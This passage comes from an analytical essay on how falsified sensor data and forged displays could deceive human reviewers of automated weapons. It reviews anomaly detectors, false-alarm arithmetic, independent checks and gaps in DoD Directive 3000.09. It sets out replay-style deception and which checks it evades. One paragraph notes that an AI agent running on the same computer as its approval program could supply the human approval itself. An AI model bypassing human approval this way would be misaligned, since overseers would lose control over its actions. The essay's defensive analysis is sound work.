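Researchers have tested model-based checks far more than other kinds. In these checks, a model predicts what the readings should be, and an alarm sounds when the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. Some models are equations written by engineers, while others are neural networks trained on records of normal operation.

In the most relevant trial, which used replay attacks, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) trained a network on 34 recorded runs of the Purdue reactor and then on 20 emergency shutdowns (*An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*). Every second, the network compressed and reconstructed the last ten seconds of nine signals. It reconstructed familiar patterns accurately, so a large error suggested that something was wrong.

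To simulate the attack, the researchers took records of emergency shutdowns and replaced one to six signals with a 20-second recording of steady operation, repeated five times, so that those signals indicated full power for 100 seconds after the shutdown had begun. At the chosen threshold, the software classified 96 to 98 percent of seconds correctly. It identified which signals were false after about ten seconds.

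These figures are less impressive than they look. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 87.5 percent of the time, because only 100 of the roughly 800 seconds in each test record were under attack. The software also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of normal seconds, or 108 seconds per hour of normal operation if that rate held. These errors would probably cluster around start-up and shutdown, which the network reconstructed least accurately.

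The recording was also easy to contradict, because the three rod movement signals were not falsified and showed the rods going in while the falsified signals indicated steady power. Stuxnet replaced all the controller's inputs together while the plant was running steadily, so the false readings agreed with one another. Vasili and colleagues did not test a complete replay of that kind.

In the other Purdue trial, with the false shutdown, the software performed well but took time to detect each attack. It flagged about 80 percent of the attacked seconds and fewer than 1 percent of normal ones. It missed the start of each attack because the substituted data looked like normal operation until the false power reading began to fall.

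*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that residual checks on drones respond well when a sensor value jumps, but miss a gradual drift until the accumulated error is large. In a simulated water plant, *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) compared two detectors against an attacker who used a model of the plant to hide the attack's effects. PASAD, which learns the normal pattern of a signal, raised an alarm soon after the attack began. A cumulative sum test was much slower and only just crossed its threshold. The researchers had set both thresholds slightly above the highest value seen in attack-free runs, which rules out false alarms in those runs but not in later operation.

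Results can depend heavily on the choice of detector. *SRLR* (2025) reports tests on the control system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. One detector flagged 99 percent of the attack data, and 99 percent of its alarms were correct. Another flagged 67 percent of the attack data, and only 23 percent of its alarms were correct.

Detectors that work well in a simulator may do worse on real equipment. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium, allowing each to flag 0.1 percent of normal data. In the simulator, the older statistical methods detected every instance of six of seven moderate disturbances. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell by different amounts, and neural networks had the lowest rates.

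Even Blakely's limit of 0.1 percent could be burdensome, since at one reading a second it allows about 86 false flags a day. *INVARLLM* (2024) points out that a low rate per reading can hide many separate interruptions, and it also counts results by attack. Operators would have one alarm to investigate if all 86 flags came in one burst, but could have dozens if the flags were scattered.

Better models may reduce the burden of false alarms. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that models cause and effect in the plant as well as correlations between readings. In tests on data from SWaT and two other test beds, it cut false alarms by 74 percent and took 3.2 milliseconds to run. If the original rate was high, many false alarms would remain; a rate of 10 percent, for example, would fall only to 2.6 percent.

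Operators also need to know why an alarm sounded. *PIA* (2026) uses a language model to write a short list of physical relations before the system goes into service, and the checks run without the model after that. An engineer can read the list, trace a false alarm to one relation and replace that relation if the plant changes. A weapon crew would have little time for this during an engagement, but technicians could do it afterwards.

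### A second person on a separate system

In one integrity check, a second person uses a different sensor, network and display, and forms a judgement before hearing the first person's. The two then compare their findings. NORAD officers did something similar in 1979 when they consulted satellites and radars.

No public trial appears to have measured how often a second person on a separate system would catch a falsified weapon display. The drone experiment by Elfar and colleagues gives only a rough idea, because one person looked at both the map and the camera. Two people would also need to be sure they meant the same target, since a reviewer and a patrol describing neighbouring trucks would disagree in a way that looked like an attack.

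### What each check can reveal

The table shows which alterations each check can reveal, assuming that the attacker has not also compromised the check.

| Check | Misleading signal at the sensor | Data altered in the controller | Data altered on the network | Picture altered by the display software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature added by the sensor | No | Yes, if the signed reading is passed on | Yes | No |
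| Signature added by the controller | No | No | Yes | No |
| Timestamp or one-time number in a signed message | No | Only if the sensor adds it | Yes, against replay | No |
| Verified start-up and attestation of the display | No | No | No | Yes, if the program has changed |
| Protected path to the screen | No | No | No | Yes |
| Separately wired instrument | Only if the signal does not mislead it too | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its own display |
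| Monitor before the controller | No | Yes | Yes | Only with its own display |
| Physical model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only with its own display |
| Second person on a separate system | Often, with a different kind of sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check that only verifies the display's data cannot correct a deceived sensor. A camera's picture of an inflatable tank would pass every such check, because the picture is accurate. Only information about the object itself can help, such as a heat reading or a report from someone nearby.

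A second sensor can also give a false confirmation. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) tested equipment that detects drones by the radio link to their handheld controllers. The equipment distinguished active links from background noise with 99.2 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But when the researchers switched on a controller with no aircraft, it wrongly confirmed a drone in 30 of 60 scans. They then trained it on such cases and limited how often it could make this mistake. Across all the drones tested, wrong confirmations fell from 35 to 5 percent, but detection of real links also fell, from 90 to 40 percent, and the equipment left 42 percent of scans undecided.

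The tests took place indoors at a distance of about two metres, with three commercial drones, so performance in the field may differ. The radio signals were genuine in every case, and no signature or timestamp would have revealed that the aircraft was missing.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose attackers falsify the display in one of every 10,000 reviews, and a check detects 95 percent of these attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal reviews. Over 10,000 reviews, it would on average flag 0.95 real attacks and about 100 normal reviews, so about one alarm in 106 would be real.

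This problem doesn't show up in test beds because attacks are so common in them. Attacks make up about 12 percent of the test readings in the SWaT data described in *SRLR*. At that rate, the same check would be right in about 93 of every 100 alarms.

A reviewer who handled ten cases a day would see a false alarm about every ten days and face a real attack about once in 2.7 years. Like the operators in GAO's report who ignored a warning light that was always red, the reviewer would learn to assume that alarms were false. If reviewers came to dismiss nine alarms in ten, they would catch less than 10 percent of attacks instead of 95 percent, even though the equipment still worked as designed.

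An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. In this example, it raises the probability of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 106. If the target is a parked truck, a reviewer can wait and call a patrol, and doing so once in every hundred reviews does little harm. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot wait, and would be wrong to hold fire on an alarm that is false 105 times in 106. Commanders should therefore decide in advance how reviewers should respond to an alarm in each kind of engagement.

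The rate of attacks will also vary. An enemy might do nothing for years and then falsify many displays in the first days of a war. If displays were falsified in one review in 100, about half the alarms would be real. Reviewers who had learned to ignore alarms in peacetime would be least prepared to respond to them when they became informative.

Adding a second check with the same error rates helps if its errors are unrelated to the first's. The result depends on how reviewers combine the two:

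| Rule, with one attack in 10,000 reviews | Attacks detected | Normal reviews flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 1% | About 1 in 106 |
| Alarm only if both checks flag the review | 90.25% | 0.01% | About 1 in 2 |
| Alarm if either check flags the review | 99.75% | 1.99% | About 1 in 200 |

Requiring both checks to agree makes an alarm much more believable but raises the share of missed attacks from 5 to 9.75 percent. It also allows a quick automatic check to run on every review and a slow one, such as a call to a patrol, only when the first raises an alarm.

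These gains shrink quickly if the checks make the same mistakes. A poor radio link could cause false alarms in both a model of the target's movement and a comparison of video with coordinates. If the second check repeated one in ten of the first's false alarms, only about one in 12 of the alarms raised by both would be real. The detection rate may also fall, because an attacker who knew about both checks would choose a deception that passed both.

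### Making attackers compromise several systems

Defenders can reply that no single check has to be perfect. An attacker who has to falsify the console, a separately wired instrument and a patrol's report needs access to all three and must keep them consistent at the same time. If one falsification fails, it may expose the others.

Stuxnet offers some support for this. Langner considers the pressure attack so elaborate that a small oversight or a change in the plant's configuration could have made it useless, or crashed the controller's program, which the Iranian engineers would have noticed. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. Each additional system that an attacker must imitate adds details that can change without warning.

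Using several integrity checks works only if the systems are separate. In an invented example, an attacker has a 30 percent chance of compromising each of three independent systems, and so a 2.7 percent chance of compromising all three. If one maintenance computer connects to all of them, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking it over, the total chance rises to about 12 percent. A fourth check maintained from the same computer would lower this only to about 11 percent, because an attacker who took over that computer could still compromise every check.

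Natanz had several shared weaknesses, including the data link between the main controller and the pressure controllers. The pressure sensors the attackers had to deceive used the same products and logic, so the attackers could reuse one method on all of them. Langner believes Stuxnet reached the plant through contractors, who could carry an infected laptop past the defences and connect it directly to critical equipment.

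He also writes that industrial protection systems often run on the same hardware as the ordinary controls, and that a few suppliers serve each industry, often with similar or identical configurations. Safety systems usually have duplicate components to cope with breakdowns, but an attacker who finds a weakness in one copy may be able to use it on all the others.

Breckenridge and colleagues note that many programs that ask a person to approve an AI agent's actions run on the same computer as the agent. An agent with enough access could supply the approval itself. Countersign moves the approval to a phone, but it depends on Apple's or Google's system for proving that the phone is genuine. A flaw in either system could affect every reviewer who used that kind of phone.

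Armed forces could list what each of their checks depends on, including its supplier, operating system, network, clock, power source and maintenance staff. If one compromised item would defeat two checks, they provide less protection than two independent ones. A reviewer's console and a backup console in different rooms may look independent but receive the same software update on the same day. Using different suppliers would reduce this risk, but crews would need more training and technicians would have more equipment to secure. A patrol's spoken report over its own radio may be a cheaper independent check.

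## What military rules require of the reviewer's display

Armed forces are more likely to pay for independent checks if a rule obliges them to. The most detailed public rule on automated weapons is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in January 2023. It requires human judgement, a clear interface, cybersecurity and testing against an adversary, but it does not require the information on the reviewer's screen to be authentic.

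### The American directive

The directive's interface rules concern usability. So that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions", the interface must be easy for a trained person to understand, give "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A falsified display could meet all of these requirements. Operators at Natanz would have found a replayed screen as readable as a live one. An official who checked a console against the listed requirements would have no reason to ask where its data came from, although a lawyer might argue that a decision based on forged data is not "informed".

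Protection against forgery has to come from the directive's security clauses, which require designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. For details, the directive refers to the department's general cybersecurity instruction, DoDI 8500.01, which lists the integrity and authentication of information among the aims of cybersecurity. A programme office that applied this instruction thoroughly would protect the data on the console, but the instruction covers all the department's computers and does not single out the reviewer's screen. A false reading could also pass authentication if it carried the controller's valid signature.

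The testing requirements address the problem more directly. Weapons must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and developers must repeat cyber tests as the weapon develops. The services must make any AI in a weapon resilient to spoofing and train crews on its limitations, including those caused by enemy action. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. A test team could demonstrate this by showing crews a mixture of true and false targets on a compromised console, but the directive would also permit the team to show only that crews judge well when the console is accurate.

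Much of the reviewer's information comes from equipment that the directive does not cover. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that films a truck, and systems that are not weapons, which may include the network that carries the footage. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, but that exclusion applies to tools for digital operations, not to the protection of weapons against hackers. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Other policies also govern drones and networks, but the directive does not make any office responsible for showing that the picture is trustworthy all the way from the sensor to the reviewer.

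The only clause that requires anyone to monitor changes in "data inputs" is part of the senior review before fielding. Weapons that need a person's approval for each target do not go through that review, and neither do the operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The clause therefore does not cover most of the weapons whose safety depends on a person watching a screen.

The directive defines a failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of function, so a crew's suspicion that its screen is wrong could count as one. The procedures for each weapon, which are rarely public, determine how the crew should respond. A weapon must break off or seek further input when it cannot stay within its limits, but this rule does little against a falsified display. The weapon may be within its limits, and if it asks for input, a deceived operator would tell it to continue.

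The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 revision dropped this clause. It was the directive's first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, who led the working group that drafted the original. Even the old clause would not have helped if the link still worked but carried false data.

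### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews. No new version appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so outsiders still rely on the 2023 text. The department may have finished a new version without announcing it. It approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

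Officials could build a better rule from the memorandum's definitions. It defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. A reviewer with a falsified display cannot monitor the weapon, so the weapon would not meet this definition even if the stop button worked. The memorandum's definition of AI security includes the integrity of data pipelines, which officials could extend to the reviewer's console. But the memorandum does not mention operators' displays, and its first aim is to speed up AI adoption. It also orders agencies to set up shared exchanges of AI data and models. These exchanges could make it easier to compare sources, or they could give several systems the same corrupted input.

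In a September 28 memo on counter-drone weapons, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must accept test results from other services, and may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when the original test was thorough, but if that test never included a false display, the omission would pass from one service to the next.

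The directive allows officials to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision on notification of such waivers and on legal reviews. The provision would help Congress find out when officials skipped the senior review, but the review itself does not require a test with false displays.

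### Other countries and institutions

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want international regulation or a ban. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations.

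Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits that a person sets beforehand. The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and secure, but it doesn't specify how these requirements apply to the reviewer's display.

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI require the ability to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour, and the American directive contains a nearly identical principle. Someone has to notice the behaviour before switching the system off, and a replay of normal readings on the display would hide it.

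The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed new binding rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit targets, duration, area and scale, and require effective human supervision that allows timely intervention. The proposal covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it would not apply to a console where a person approves each strike.

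Governments meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons came closest to naming the threat in the 11 guiding principles they adopted in 2019. Under one of them, states should consider safeguards for new weapons of this kind, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". States don't have to adopt the safeguards, and the principles are not binding.

| Text | Must the information be authentic? | Must it come from more than one source? | Must testers try false data on reviewers? | What if the display is suspect? |
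|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Only through general cybersecurity rules | No | No, though they must test against an adversary | Depends on each weapon's procedures |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No | No | No | The system must allow people to switch it off |
| Red Cross proposals, 2021 | No | No | No | The supervisor must be able to intervene in time |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | States should consider safeguards against spoofing | No | No | No specific rule |

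Article 36, a British campaign group that popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", proposed a stronger requirement in a 2016 paper, which included accurate information for the user among the elements of such control. Accuracy is a more useful requirement than clarity because a clear console can still show false information. Armed forces would still need a way to check accuracy when an enemy may be supplying the data.

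The law of war fills part of the gap. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If a patrol can see the truck and its radio works, calling the patrol may be feasible and therefore required. But whether people acted lawfully depends on the information they had at the time. A reviewer who approved a strike because of a convincing forgery would probably have acted lawfully, and would have had no duty to cancel it if the mistake never became apparent.

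### How much time a reviewer has

A person who approves each engagement relies on the display to know what the target is, where it is, whether it is still there and who is nearby. The time available for review varies widely in published accounts. In August 2021, American personnel watched a car in Kabul by drone for about eight hours before they struck it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The video was genuine, but the reviewers misread it. Eight hours would have been long enough to consult other sources, so having enough time does not guarantee that reviewers will use it.

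The Israeli magazine *+972*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that officers in the Gaza war had spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the sources were right, a reviewer would have had no time to consult anything beyond the screen.

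In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile homing in on its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The inquiry thought a better-equipped crew would probably have been better placed to resolve the confusion. In a minute, a crew may have time to ask one question of someone who already has the answer, but only if the line is already open.

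The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. The signal gave the battery's crew an independent channel, but the lack of a reply counted against the aircraft. An attacker who can jam such a channel may not need to forge a reply.

A person who watches a weapon and can stop it relies on the display to know what the weapon is doing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew, reacting to a false missile track, brought its launchers to readiness while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired at once. Someone could cause the same result deliberately by making the display show the wrong mode.

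Defending a ship leaves even less time. A radar antenna 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in roughly a minute and a half, and at three times that speed in about half a minute. The interceptor needs part of this time to reach the missile. A supervisor would have time to consult only a source that was already connected, such as another ship's radar with its own link and screen.

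When a person sets limits beforehand and the weapon operates alone, the planning display shows the important facts: the map, the positions of friendly troops and civilians, and the expected targets. Planners often have hours, so they can telephone a unit in the area or check a second set of images. After launch, nobody can correct a false picture unless the weapon accepts a recall order. Even an accurate picture may go out of date while the weapon searches.

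### Software that merges many sensors

Reviewers increasingly see one recommended target that software has assembled from many sources. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an account by the Azerbaijani news agency Report of a GAO study of ten AI projects, describes automatic target recognition as the American military's main priority. The Army plans to give its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle AI sensors that find and track enemy drones in real time. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that help small units make decisions when they have no contact with their commanders. Such a unit could not ask headquarters about a doubtful target and would depend on its own soldiers for an independent check.

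The unpublished American targeting doctrine envisages AI that compares data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity of collected information", according to the report carried by NDTV. If an attacker falsified one drone's video, such AI could compare it with data from a radar and a second drone, and might detect the forgery much faster than a person could. But an attacker who controlled the comparison software, or its link to the console, could make the reviewer see three sources in agreement when they conflicted.

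The sources may also share an origin. If two units pass on a radar's report and the software also receives it directly, one false track can appear to have three confirmations.

The reviewer would be better protected if the console showed where each piece of information came from and let them open the original feed. The directive requires "data sources" that relevant personnel can audit, but an audit after the strike would satisfy this wording, so the directive does not guarantee that the reviewer can see the sources in time.

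It is also unclear whether the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons, covers the merging software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the department adopted this view in its update, the directive's requirements for interfaces and testing would apply to the software that produces the reviewer's picture.

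Some targeting experts hope for software that automatically compares targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to examine. For buildings, a public map is a useful independent check because an attacker inside a military network does not control it. But the map may be years out of date, and it cannot show whether a truck is carrying ammunition today.

### Natanz and the battlefield

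Replayed data can pass as live more easily at a plant in steady operation than on a battlefield. The pressures at Natanz changed so little that 21 seconds of readings could stand in for two hours. A false view of a road has to match the weather, the light and the movements of nearby troops, and soldiers, allied aircraft and civilians with telephones may see the same road. Stuxnet's makers could also study a fixed plant, whereas armed forces move their equipment and rearrange their networks.

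In other respects, an automated weapon is easier to attack than the plant Stuxnet sabotaged. Stuxnet had to stay hidden for months, but a forged target has to convince a reviewer only once, perhaps for less than a minute, and nobody can undo the strike.

Suppose a false display has a 5 percent chance of being exposed each minute on a busy battlefield and a 0.01 percent chance at a steady plant. A two-hour deception at the plant then has a 1.2 percent chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one of 20 such deceptions is 21 percent. A one-minute deception on the battlefield has a 5 percent chance of discovery, although the chance per minute is 500 times higher than at the plant. If the reviewer waits ten minutes before approving the strike, the chance rises to 40 percent. The rates are invented, but they show why a battlefield's many observers protect a reviewer much better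 when the reviewer has time to wait.

A defensive battery on a quiet watch resembles Natanz most closely, because its screen may show little for weeks. But replaying a recording of an empty sky could only keep the crew from firing. To hide a wrongful strike, an attacker would have to make the engagement look like routine operation or a justified response. A supervisor at a distant console would not hear the launch. A crew beside the launcher would, much as staff at Natanz could have heard the rotors slow down, but they might have only seconds left to destroy the missile.

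### Whether the reviewer still adds protection

Researchers disagree about how much a human reviewer adds when the machine supplies the information. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), studied air defence systems and concluded that automation had already reduced many operators to a minimal role, and that operators often lack the time, the understanding of the system and the knowledge of the situation they would need to question its decisions. John Hawley, one of the researchers behind the Army's primer on automation, argued in 2017 that an automated weapon in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Neither work is about falsified displays, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to such displays, which would mislead even an expert crew.

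Scharre argues that people remain a valuable safeguard because they can recognise when a machine is wrong and stop it before the error spreads. His book opens with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. Petrov reported a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the satellites' false warning. Petrov later said he had not been certain, so the case shows that a reviewer can stop an error, but not how often reviewers would do so.

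Petrov had knowledge of American strategy that did not come from the screen, a second kind of sensor to wait for, and superiors who relied on his report. An attacker who knew what he expected might have shown him hundreds of missiles instead of five, leaving the radars as the main protection. The Patriot crew in 2003 had the authority to hold fire but had little separate information and only about a minute to decide. Bode and Watts's objection is therefore strongest for weapons that defend against fast attacks, where even an attentive supervisor may have nothing else to consult. Scharre's argument is more convincing for a strike on a parked truck, if the reviewer has a separate source, can refuse without penalty, and can send a stop command that bypasses the suspect console. The American directive requires a way to deactivate the weapon's functions but does not require a separate source or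 a separate route for the command.
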